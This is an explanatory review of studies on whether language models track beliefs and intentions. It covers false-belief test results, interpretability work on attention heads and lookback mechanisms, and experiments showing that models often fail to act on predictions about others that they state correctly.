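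These errors also bear on what a model's success means. A child who hears the Sally-Anne story has to set aside her own knowledge of where the marble is. Strachan and colleagues suggest that GPT models don't have this difficulty. The models don't move a body through the world or track hidden objects for their own purposes, so they have no viewpoint that could conflict with Sally's. If so, a pass is less impressive in a model than in a child, because the model doesn't have to do the hardest part of the task.

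The mistakes of o1-preview fit this argument. A three-year-old wrongly names the object's real location, whereas o1-preview made mistakes only on true-belief questions. GPT-4o, however, mostly made the three-year-old's mistake. Even if a model has no viewpoint, the story includes the object's real location, which can make that location a more likely answer. Sahin and colleagues have found parts of some models that respond when a belief conflicts with the facts, so even a model without a viewpoint may have a conflict to resolve.

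### Beliefs about beliefs about beliefs

Stories with more layers of belief are harder for people. A typical question from the test that de Haan and colleagues used is whether Ama thought that Matthias believed that Hannah liked him. A reader has to keep three people's mental states apart to answer it.

In 2023 van Duijn and colleagues compared 11 models with children aged seven to ten on advanced tests, including second-order stories, and most models did worse than the children. A year later Winnie Street and colleagues reported that GPT-4 and Google's Flan-PaLM performed at or near adult level on higher-order questions.

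By 2026 the second-order Sally-Anne stories were nearly as easy for reasoning models as the first-order ones. In de Haan and colleagues' study, GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Claude got full marks on three stories of each kind. Grok-3-mini made one mistake, attributing to one character something that only another character knew.

The same models then answered true-or-false questions that involved two to five layers. With reasoning, Claude got every one right. The other models made mistakes only on questions with three layers, so extra layers evidently didn't make the questions harder. These models missed the same few questions, so the wording or some detail of the story may have caused the mistakes.

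A model can succeed at the fifth layer without understanding people better than most adults do. Adults struggle partly because they have to hold the whole chain in memory, which a model with the full text doesn't have to do. The true-or-false format also makes success easier, since guessing gets about half the answers right.

### How far language alone can go

Most of these studies tested a few commercial models, whose developers disclose little about their training. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) instead tested 41 models that anyone can download, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5 families. They wanted to know how much of people's performance on false-belief stories could come from patterns in language alone.

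They used 192 passages that Trott and other colleagues had written for a 2023 study of GPT-3. In half of them the character sees the object move, and in half he doesn't. For each passage they calculated

log odds = log *P*(first place) − log *P*(second place)

where *P* is the probability that the model gives to that place as the next word. The result is positive if the model favours the place where the character left the object. A model that takes account of what the character knows should have higher log odds when he missed the move.

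Fourteen of the 41 models (34 per cent) showed this difference clearly. Average accuracy was 56.4 per cent, not far above guessing, and the best models reached 74.5 per cent. The 613 people, who each completed one passage, were right 82.7 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for every tenfold increase in model size, but the best results came from versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion adjustable values, fewer than half as many as the largest models had.

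Accuracy alone doesn't show whether language patterns could explain how people answer. If people chose "basket" or "box" only because one word fitted the passage better, a good enough language model would predict their answers, and knowing whether the character had seen the move wouldn't improve the prediction. That knowledge did improve the prediction for all 41 models. Even the best model's log odds accounted for only 26 per cent of the variation in people's answers from passage to passage.

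Both people and models were more likely to name the first place when the final sentence was "John thinks the book is in the" than when it was "John looks for the book in the". English speakers often use "thinks" when a belief is doubtful or false, which a model could learn from text. The size of this effect in people was close to the middle of the range for the models, but the effect of what the character knew was larger in people than in any of the 41 models.

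Trott and colleagues conclude that exposure to language can produce some sensitivity to what a character knows, but less than people have, even though the models were trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. This supports Kosinski's idea that some of the ability can emerge from ordinary text. The study doesn't establish how much can be learned from language at most, because it left out the strongest commercial models and accuracy was still rising with model size.

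## How models arrive at false-belief answers

Asking whether a language model has a theory of mind can mean asking whether it gives the same answers as people or whether it reaches them by the same computation, and Hu and colleagues separate these two questions. Different computations can give the same answers, as when someone recalls a product from a memorised multiplication table instead of multiplying. A stronger claim is that people and models share a computation that works like a theory, in that it represents how beliefs and desires lead to actions and infers mental states from those actions.

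Researchers can't tell from a model's answers alone how it produced them, because more than one procedure could always fit the answers collected so far, including answers to altered stories. Some researchers have therefore looked at what happens inside models as they answer. They have mostly studied models that anyone can download, because outsiders can't examine the workings of the strongest commercial ones.

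### Attention heads and swapped activity

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it updates in a series of layers. Components called attention heads move information between tokens. At each token, a head computes a "query", compares it with a "key" at every earlier token, and copies information from the tokens whose keys match best. For example, when a model is about to output where Sally will look, a head at the last token may copy information from the word "basket".

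Early studies mostly used probes, simple classifiers that researchers train to read a particular fact from a model's activity. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) summarises this work. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues showed that probes could read off what different characters believed, and that altering the relevant activity changed how well the model did on theory of mind questions. Other researchers examined how stable such representations are when the prompt changes, or proposed conditions a representation should meet before anyone calls it a belief. One condition is that the model uses the representation, because a successful probe shows only that the information is there.

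Causal mediation analysis tests for use by swapping activity between two matched prompts:

1. Run the model on one prompt, the source, and save the output of a single head at the last token before the answer.
2. Run the model on the other prompt, the target, but replace that head's output with the saved one.
3. Measure how far the swap moves the model towards the answer it should give if the head carries the information in question.

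The measurement uses logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. If *L* is the logit of an answer, the head's score is

(*L*predicted − *L*original) after the swap − (*L*predicted − *L*original) before the swap

Suppose the model prefers "Elm Avenue" to "Juniper Lane" by 3 logits before the swap and by 1 logit after it. The head scores 2, so the swap multiplied the odds of "Juniper Lane" over "Elm Avenue" by about 7 (*e*²). The model would still answer "Elm Avenue", so a head can have a clear effect without changing the answer by itself.

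### Beliefs, photographs and Python lists

Sahin and colleagues used this method to test whether models solve false-belief stories with mechanisms specific to beliefs. They mainly studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model with about 14 billion adjustable values and 1,920 attention heads in 48 layers, and repeated some analyses on Google's Gemma-2-27B.

In one of their stories, Alice passes a food truck on Elm Avenue. Once she is out of sight, the owner drives it to Juniper Lane, and the model has to say where Alice would go to find it. In the true-belief version, she sees him move it. In the photograph version, a photographer replaces Alice and takes a picture of the truck before or after the move, and the model has to say where the picture shows the truck.

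The third version is a short Python program that involves no beliefs. It creates a list called *a*, makes a copy called *b*, and changes an item in *a*. The copy still has the old item, much as Alice still has her old belief. If the program instead makes *b* a second name for the same list, the item changes under both names, as in a true-belief story.

The researchers varied whether there was a mismatch between the representation and the current facts, what the right answer was, or both. The food-truck story can illustrate all three designs:

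| What differs | Source prompt | Target prompt | Predicted answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch only | Alice misses a move from Elm to Juniper (answer: Elm) | Alice sees a move from Juniper to Elm (answer: Elm) | Juniper |
| Answer only | Alice misses a move from Juniper to Elm (answer: Juniper) | Alice misses a move from Elm to Juniper (answer: Elm) | Juniper |
| Both | Alice misses a move from Elm to Juniper (answer: Elm) | Alice sees a move from Elm to Juniper (answer: Juniper) | Elm |

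When the prompts differ only in the mismatch, the right answer to both is "Elm Avenue", so swapping in a head that merely carries those words should change nothing. But swapping in a head that signals "her belief is out of date" should push the model towards the truck's old location in the target story, Juniper Lane, which is the wrong answer to both prompts.

In Qwen, the heads that signalled a mismatch were mostly in layers 29 to 35, and the heads that retrieved the answer were mostly in layers 36 to 46. The two groups shared only five heads in the belief task. When both the mismatch and the answer differed, each head's score was close to the sum of its scores in the other two designs. The actual scores correlated at .98 with these sums, compared with .81 with the mismatch scores alone and .72 with the answer scores alone. In Gemma, the correlation with the sums was .99. So these models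 seem to solve the task by first working out whether a representation is out of date and then retrieving the old or the new value.

Mostly the same attention heads did this in all three versions. Heads' mismatch scores on the belief stories correlated at .76 with their scores on the photograph stories and at .87 with those on the Python programs.

The researchers also tried transferring the signal between versions, because a correlation doesn't show that the heads carry the same signal in each. They chose 22 mismatch heads and calculated how each head's average output differed between prompts with and without a mismatch. They then added this difference to the heads' outputs while the model answered belief questions. The difference from belief stories moved the model towards the other location by 20.9 logits more than a random change of the same size. The corresponding figures were 23.2 for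 photograph stories and 15.6 for Python programs.

Transfer in other directions was weaker. On photograph questions, the signal from beliefs was 68 per cent as effective as the photographs' own signal, and the signal from Python was 23 per cent as effective. The three versions therefore share much of the mechanism, but probably not all of it.

### How far the evidence goes

In all the food-truck stories, the outdated answer is the first place mentioned. The mismatch heads might therefore signal only that the model should name the first place, a shortcut that standard false-belief stories don't rule out. The researchers could separate a mismatch from word position more easily in Python, where they used comments as filler to keep the right answer at the same distance from the start and the end of both programs in a pair. Swapping the heads' outputs had about as much effect as before, so the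 heads don't just encode an exact position. But the old value still came before the new one. A story that mentioned the new location first ("Bob drove the truck to Juniper Lane from Elm Avenue") would be a useful further test.

It is less clear how the mismatch signal leads to the answer. Sahin and colleagues edited the model's activity just before the layers with the main answer-fetching heads. In false-belief stories, removing the signal made these heads attend more to the truck's current location than to its old one, but accuracy fell only from 97 to 94 per cent. Adding the signal to true-belief stories lowered accuracy more, from 93 to 64 per cent. The heads' attention is therefore only part of the explanation.

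The study covers two models and three simple story templates, which involve one character's belief and no beliefs about beliefs. Sahin and colleagues don't rule out that some steps are specific to beliefs. Their swaps might well miss such steps, because they changed activity only at the last token. By then, the model may already have computed whether Alice saw the truck move, and the mismatch heads may just pass on the result.

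### Keeping track of who knows what

Prakash and colleagues also looked at earlier parts of the text. In their stories, two characters in a restaurant each fill an opaque container. For example, Bob fills one with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that character couldn't know. A character who missed something is therefore ignorant rather than mistaken. However, the researchers also report finding the mechanism in a separate set of stories that includes false beliefs.

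Prakash and colleagues found that Meta's Llama-3-70B labels characters, containers and drinks by order of appearance. At the word "coffee", it stores the labels for "second character", "second container" and "second drink". When asked what Carla believes about her container, the model uses the labels for Carla and the container to find the drink's label, then uses that label to find the word "coffee". They call each of these retrievals a lookback.

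One of their swaps gives especially good evidence that the model uses such labels. They paired the original story with another in which Carla comes first and fills her container with tea. The answers are "coffee" and "tea". When they copied activity at the last token from the tea story into the coffee story, the result depended on the layer:

- After layer 56, the model answered "tea", so the activity there already contained the word itself.
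- Between layers 34 and 52, it answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories.

"Beer" makes sense if the activity in the earlier layers represents "the first drink", which is tea in the tea story but Bob's beer in the coffee story.

Another lookback accounts for who can see whom. When a story states that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model stores a marker at that sentence and uses it when it processes the question. When the researchers copied the model's internal activity from a story in which Bob can see Carla into one in which he can't, the answer changed from "unknown" to the drink in her container. Because the stories had only two characters, the researchers couldn't establish exactly what information the model retrieves this way.

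The two studies complement each other. Sahin and colleagues suggest that their mismatch signal determines whether the model uses the old or the current value, and that a lookback then finds the corresponding word. But Prakash and colleagues didn't include photograph stories for comparison, so their results don't show that lookbacks are specific to beliefs. Earlier research had already found that models use similar labels to keep track of objects and their properties.

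### Damaging a few parameters

Another approach is to damage part of a model and see which abilities get worse. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) looked for parameters (the model's adjustable values) that mattered for false-belief tasks but not for predicting ordinary text. They changed as few as about one in 100,000 parameters and tested the models on Kosinski's tasks. The table shows accuracy before and after the change for five of the models.

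| Model | False belief, contents story | False belief, transfer story | Character told about the move | Average of all eight story types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 66% → 32% | 48% → 20% | 73% → 51% | 62% → 49% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 88% → 96% | 68% → 64% | 47% → 23% | 61% → 52% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55% → 25% | 43% → 13% | 70% → 55% | 67% → 43% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 19% → 55% | 11% → 13% | 48% → 40% | 38% → 38% |
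| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 74% → 73% | 61% → 63% | 78% → 79% | 62% → 63% |

Random changes had no such effect, so these parameters matter, but they aren't specific to false beliefs. Scores on true-belief controls often fell too, and some false-belief scores rose. The damaged models also tended to do worse at repeating a passage word for word and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and understanding. The averages probably exaggerate the typical effect, because Wu and colleagues tried many levels of damage and reported the one that lowered each model's theory of mind score most.

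They trace the effect to rotary position encoding, which many models use to represent each word's position in the text. Jamba doesn't use it, and no comparable damage lowered its scores, but Jamba also differs from the other models in other ways. A model that tracks word positions poorly will do poorly on any question about who put what where, whether or not it involves beliefs.

In a Stevens Institute of Technology press release about the published version, Denghui Zhang, one of the researchers, says that models use these patterns "to form internal 'beliefs' and make social inferences". The results support the more modest conclusion that models need to represent word positions accurately to answer questions about stories.

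### A general mechanism can still track beliefs

These studies are evidence against a dedicated mind-reading module, at least as the main explanation for models' success on simple false-belief stories. Mostly the same attention heads handled the stories and the copying of a Python list, a task that should have little to do with a module for reasoning about minds. The results also count against the idea that models merely memorise false-belief stories, since the programs contain no story.

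Models that track outdated records can still be tracking beliefs, though some researchers may conclude otherwise. A belief is a kind of record, and it can be out of date. A model could use the same process for beliefs and other records and still be tracking beliefs, just as someone who uses the same arithmetic to count votes and apples is still counting votes. Children may also rely partly on a general understanding of representation when they pass false-belief stories.

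The more important question is whether the model connects the record to the right person and uses it as a belief. Prakash and colleagues provide some evidence of the connection, because the models they tested kept track of which character had filled which container. There is less evidence about whether models use the record as a belief. People predict what someone will do by combining that person's beliefs and desires, as in the story about Sally and the frog. None of these studies tested whether the mismatch signal or the lookbacks also contribute to such predictions.

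The models may still differ from people in how they reach their answers. In people, a region of the brain responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs, though researchers disagree about why. A brain region is also hard to compare with a set of attention heads. Hu and colleagues distinguish between matching people's answers and matching the computation that produces them. Some models match people's answers on simple stories, but nobody has shown that they share people's computation.

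Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, adapted a method from brain imaging to look for specialised parts of models. They identified the units (single numbers in a layer's output) whose activity differed most between stories about mental states and other stories, including false-photograph stories. They set these units, at most 1 per cent of the total, to zero in 20 models. Theory of mind scores fell more than when they zeroed the same number of units whose activity differed least. However, scores on tracking objects fell by a similar amount. Units can therefore respond differently to stories about minds and still contribute to other tasks.

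### What is known about hints

There appears to be no comparable study of the hinting task. The closest evidence comes from the same experiment by Tsvilodub and colleagues, who also tested the models on pragmatics, the interpretation of what speakers mean beyond their literal words. These tests included multiple-choice questions about indirect remarks. Switching off the units also lowered pragmatics scores, which suggests that models use some of the same units for both kinds of task.

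This is weak evidence about hints, because the main result averages over many pragmatics tests, from sarcasm to implied answers. The drop in pragmatics scores also wasn't clearly larger than the drop on tests of grammar and basic inference. When the researchers chose units by comparing deceptive and ironic remarks with literal or meaningless ones, switching those units off didn't have the predicted effect. If models had specialised machinery for working out what speakers mean, this comparison should have been among the best ways to find it.

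Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied a different kind of unstated wish, in which a user shares something they have made and wants either recognition or criticism. When the user didn't state the wish but gave a clue, such as that the object was a birthday present for their mother or was going in their portfolio, probes identified the wish 87 to 95 per cent of the time in six models. The clues account for part of this accuracy, since a classifier that used only the words in the prompt was right 65 per cent of the time.

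The models didn't always use the information that the probes could detect. Even when users had made clear that they wanted recognition, a small Qwen model held back unrequested feedback only 65 per cent of the time. Kwon raised this to 98 per cent by adding a signal for that wish to the model's activity. Three of the six models had a marked gap between what the probes could detect and how the model responded. A model that answers a hint poorly may therefore have represented what the speaker wanted without using it.

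The stories about Jonathan and the broken heater come in matched pairs, so they would suit a study of hints similar to Sahin and colleagues' study. Sahin and colleagues expect their mismatch heads to matter only in tasks that involve a difference between two states of affairs. If they are right, swapping these heads' outputs should affect whether a model interprets Jonathan's remark as a request, but have little effect on its answer about Patsy's suitcases, where nobody is mistaken.

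## Whether test scores predict how a model treats others

Patients who score higher on the hinting task tend to do somewhat better at everyday tasks and in role-played conversations, which is one reason schizophrenia researchers recommend the task. The equivalent check for a language model would compare its answers about characters in stories with how it behaves when interacting with a partner, an opponent or a user.

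Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them. A check of whether test scores predict how a model treats others would compare the two. Psychologists usually test only the first, because they can assume that people act on their predictions. Riemer and colleagues argue that we can't assume this about a model. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, calls the difference between the two abilities the knowing-doing gap.

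### Losing to an opponent who always plays rock

Riemer and colleagues had models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a program that made the same move every time. A win earned 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Against constant rock, the best strategy is to play paper and earn 1 point a round. The researchers measured how far each model fell short of this:

regret per round = (best possible total − actual total) / number of rounds

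A player who chooses at random averages 0 points, which is a regret of 1. The researchers also asked the models to predict the opponent's moves, and calculated the regret each model would have had if it had always played the move that beats the one it predicted.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret if it had acted on them | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
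| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 97% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| LLaMA-2 70B Chat | 92% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 97% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B | 64% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

In rock-paper-scissors, LLaMA-2 70B predicted nearly every move its opponent made but still played about as badly as someone choosing at random. Mixing the three moves evenly is the only strategy that no opponent can exploit, but it also fails to take advantage of imperfect opponents, such as one who always plays rock. The people who use chatbots also play imperfectly.

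The researchers put Mixtral's prediction into the prompt before each choice, to test whether the models had lacked access to their predictions when choosing a move. Mixtral's regret was still 0.64, though acting on those predictions would have reduced it to 0.12. Even when the researchers told Llama-3 70B the opponent's actual next move, its regret was 0.24, three times that of the simple program. They suspect that the long record of earlier rounds in the prompt made it harder to work out the right move.

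By contrast, the DeepSeek model, which was trained to reason, played almost perfectly but predicted only 64 per cent of the moves. Predicting moves well and playing well therefore don't guarantee each other. Against opponents that reacted to its moves, the model's regret in rock-paper-scissors rose to 0.91.

This experiment shows that a model can make a correct prediction about someone and then fail to act on it. It doesn't directly test the understanding of beliefs or intentions, because anyone can predict an opponent who always plays rock by counting past moves, as the simple program did.

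### Mary and the mouldy crisps

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) looked for a similar gap using stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, if she paid, whether that was reasonable. The story never states what Mary sees or thinks, so the model has to infer that she can't see inside the can.

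The researchers had language models write 3,600 stories and kept the 1,147 that three human annotators all judged valid. They tested 21 models, including five in this table. Guessing would score 50 per cent on each question.

| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
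| DeepSeek R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

GPT-4o almost always answered correctly that the character didn't know about the problem, but then usually called her behaviour unreasonable. In another story, Emily's neighbour sees her carrying a toolbox but can't see the venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep a safe distance and call animal control. When the researchers told it to think step by step, it gave the same answer, on the grounds that the neighbour would be worried about the snake.

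The models did much better when the prompt included their own answer to the awareness question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67 to 97 per cent on behaviour and from 25 to 84 per cent on judgement. GPT-4o improved to 83 per cent on behaviour but only 42 per cent on judgement. The models' errors were therefore largely due to not using what they could correctly state.

However, the stories have no true-belief controls. The character is always unaware, so the right answer to the awareness question is always "no", and her behaviour is always reasonable. Whatever it understood about her, a model that tends to answer "no" would do well on the awareness question, and one that tends to find fault would do badly on the judgement question. The researchers tried rewording the judgement question for three models and it didn't help, but that doesn't rule out a tendency to find fault.

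The published scores also allow a rough version of the check that researchers make with patients. Across the 21 models, awareness scores correlate at about .7 with behaviour scores but at about −.2 with judgement scores. Much of the correlation with behaviour comes from the weakest models. Ten models scored above 95 per cent on awareness, and their judgement scores ranged from 10 to 66 per cent. Once models reach the ceiling on the direct awareness question, their scores on it are of little use for predicting their behaviour and judgement scores.

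*SimpleToM* is about belief, specifically what people don't know. It doesn't test how a model treats anyone, because the model only answers questions about strangers.

### Asking, telling and passing

In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Ackerman (2026) instead made the model a player in a text-based game. The model belongs to a team of two that plays against another team. Players enter and leave a room while others move objects between containers. The model can ask another player what a container holds, tell another player what one holds, or pass. At the end of the turn, one player has to name what is in a particular container. A correct answer earns that player's team a point, while each act of asking or telling deducts half a point.

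The best action depends on who has to answer and who knows what. If the teammate has to answer and didn't see the object being moved, the model should tell them about the move. If the teammate already knows, the model should pass. If the model has to answer and was outside while others stayed in the room, it should ask its teammate, because someone may have moved the object.

Ackerman tested 28 models, with and without reasoning before they acted. Without reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. Some newer models tracked what others knew as well as people did, but none did notably better than chance at recognising when their own information might be out of date.

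To find out why, Ackerman gave some of the more successful models two other versions of the task, again without reasoning. One asked what a player knew or believed instead of asking the model to choose an action. The other kept the choice of action but listed what every player knew.

| What the model must keep track of | Choosing an action | Answering a question | Choosing an action with the list |
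|---|---|---|---|
| Its own knowledge | 53% | 62% | 92% |
| Its teammate's knowledge | 89% | 95% | 98% |
| Whether its teammate's belief is true or false | 64% | 99.7% (false beliefs only) | 97% |

The last row shows the clearest gap between answering and acting. These models almost always answered what amounts to a Sally-Anne question correctly, but they chose the right action only 64 per cent of the time. Without reasoning, models tended to tell the teammate the answer even when the teammate already believed it. That wastes half a point, but it doesn't mean they had overlooked a false belief.

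The difficulty with self-knowledge is different, because the models did badly even when they only had to answer a question. The penalty for asking can't be the main reason they didn't ask. Asking loses half a point and a correct answer earns one, so a player who thinks the object probably hasn't moved should pass. But the models usually chose correctly under the same payoffs once they had the list.

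With reasoning, the best models did almost perfectly on the tasks about other players, and some matched people at judging their own knowledge. The human group was only ten people, recruited through online groups interested in AI alignment. Ackerman uses their results mainly to confirm that the game is playable. Children also seem to recognise their own ignorance relatively late, after the age of five.

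The game involves reading intentions as well as beliefs, because the model has to recognise that an opponent, unlike a teammate, doesn't want it to win. Models that reasoned were better at withholding information from opponents and more likely to lie to them, which the rules allowed.

### Opponents that adapt

In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested 2,099 model agents and 251 people in two games against programs that changed tactics, as opponents in real contests do. The agents were separate runs of models from four families.

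In the inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The models and people always played the employee, for 150 rounds. The employer was a program that learned from the employee's choices and accounted for how its own choices would affect the employee's expectations. To do well, a player had to form a second-order belief, in this case a belief about what the employer expected.

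The researchers also tested three of the models by asking them to predict the employer's choice before making their own. People averaged about 27 points a round.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prediction first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Not tested |

GPT-5 did not differ significantly from people, and neither did GPT-4.1 when it predicted first. Predicting first helped GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini, although only GPT-4.1's predictions were better than chance, while DeepSeek's were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse. Some of the benefit probably came from the models varying their choices more, which made them harder to anticipate. With the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek chose to work in about 1 per cent of rounds and GPT-4.1 in about 5 per cent. When they predicted first, DeepSeek chose to work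 in 40 per cent and GPT-4.1 in 47 per cent.

The other game was rock-paper-scissors against three programs of increasing sophistication. GPT-5 beat people's average score against all three. People did slightly worse as the opponent became more sophisticated, while GPT-5 did better. DeepSeek did worse than people overall. Predicting first didn't raise its average, but its scores then fell less steeply as the opponent became more sophisticated.

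GPT-5's prompt listed the last ten rounds, whereas people had to remember them and choose within three seconds, so its lead doesn't establish that it reasons better about opponents than people do. But these results suggest that the failures of Mixtral and LLaMA-2 don't reflect a permanent limit of language models.

Both games test beliefs about what an opponent will do and what the opponent expects. They involve intention only in the narrow sense of what a player plans to do next, since nobody is trying to communicate anything.

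### When the user is mistaken

A chatbot usually talks with its user, who can also have false beliefs. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 models with questions of the form "I believe that *p*. Do I believe that *p*?" The answer is yes, whether or not *p* is true. On average, models correctly answered 54.4 per cent of first-person questions and 80.7 per cent of third-person ones, which ask about someone else's belief.

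The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), covers 24 models and 13,000 questions. GPT-4o acknowledged 98.2 per cent of users' true beliefs but only 64.4 per cent of their false ones. DeepSeek R1 acknowledged over 90 per cent of the true beliefs but only 14.4 per cent of the false ones.

DeepSeek R1 can probably represent a false belief, since it did well on many of the stories described earlier. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, an expert commenting in Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify*, describes the problem as a premature fact check. The model corrects the claim when it should first register that the user believes it.

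People rarely ask whether they believe something they have just said they believe, so a cooperative listener might assume that the user wants to know whether the claim is true. Four-year-olds similarly seem to look for a catch in an obvious true-belief question. Some of the models' errors on this test of belief may therefore come from a reasonable guess about the user's intention. To check this, researchers could embed the belief in an ordinary request. For example, a user who thinks the chemist closes at eight, when it closes at six, could ask for help planning her evening. A good assistant would notice that her plan depends on the mistake and tell her.

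### Hints to the assistant

The hinting task appears to have no established version in which the user gives the hint and the model has to respond to it. Kwon's study of users with an unstated wish for praise or criticism comes close. There too, some models failed to act on the wish even though probes could detect it in their internal activity.

Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, scored a listener's action instead of an explanation of the hint. They used GPT-4o-mini to play both characters in 200 short simulations, each ending in an indirect or ironic remark. The model then chose the listener's action from four options. In one simulation, the speaker asks "Can you open the window?" when the handle is broken. The best response is to tell the speaker about the handle if only the listener knows it is broken, and to try to open the window if only the speaker knows.

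This design tests belief and intention together, as the story of Jonathan and the broken heater does. GPT-4o-mini often chose the wrong action, and it did no better when the prompt stated what each character knew about the other's knowledge. Lombardi and Lenci conclude that its apparent theory of mind may come from shallow associations. That is a broad conclusion from one small model, especially without scores from people on the same items. Some of the expected answers are also debatable. When both characters know that the handle is broken, the question is supposed to mean "Can the window be opened anyway?", but it could equally be a request to try.

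A test with a real assistant could use similar pairs. Suppose a user tells an assistant that controls her lights, "It's getting dark in here." In one version, she doesn't know the bulb has failed, and the assistant should tell her. In the other, she reported the failure a minute ago, so she is probably just complaining. Scoring would need care, because an assistant that asks "Shall I turn on the lamp?" has understood the hint even though it hasn't acted on it.

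### The same gap in people

People also fail to use what they know about other minds. Gu and colleagues cite the psychologist Ian Apperly, who distinguishes working out someone's perspective from remembering it and using it. In one task, a "director" who can't see all the objects tells participants which ones to pick up. Adults often choose one that is hidden from him. Some readers in Trott and Bergen's experiments knew that Jonathan had seen the warning light but still took his remark about the cold as a request.

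A gap between knowing and acting is therefore not enough to show that a model lacks theory of mind, because many adults have one too. But the gap seems to be smaller in people. When Gu and colleagues gave people 50 of their stories, accuracy fell much less than GPT-5's from the awareness question to the other two. Ackerman's ten players did about equally well on every part of the game.

The errors may also have different causes. People tend to make mistakes when they are hurried or distracted, whereas the models in these studies were given the whole story or a record of recent rounds. An adult who correctly predicted "rock" 97 times out of 100 would be very unlikely to play scissors, which loses to rock, as often as paper, which beats it.
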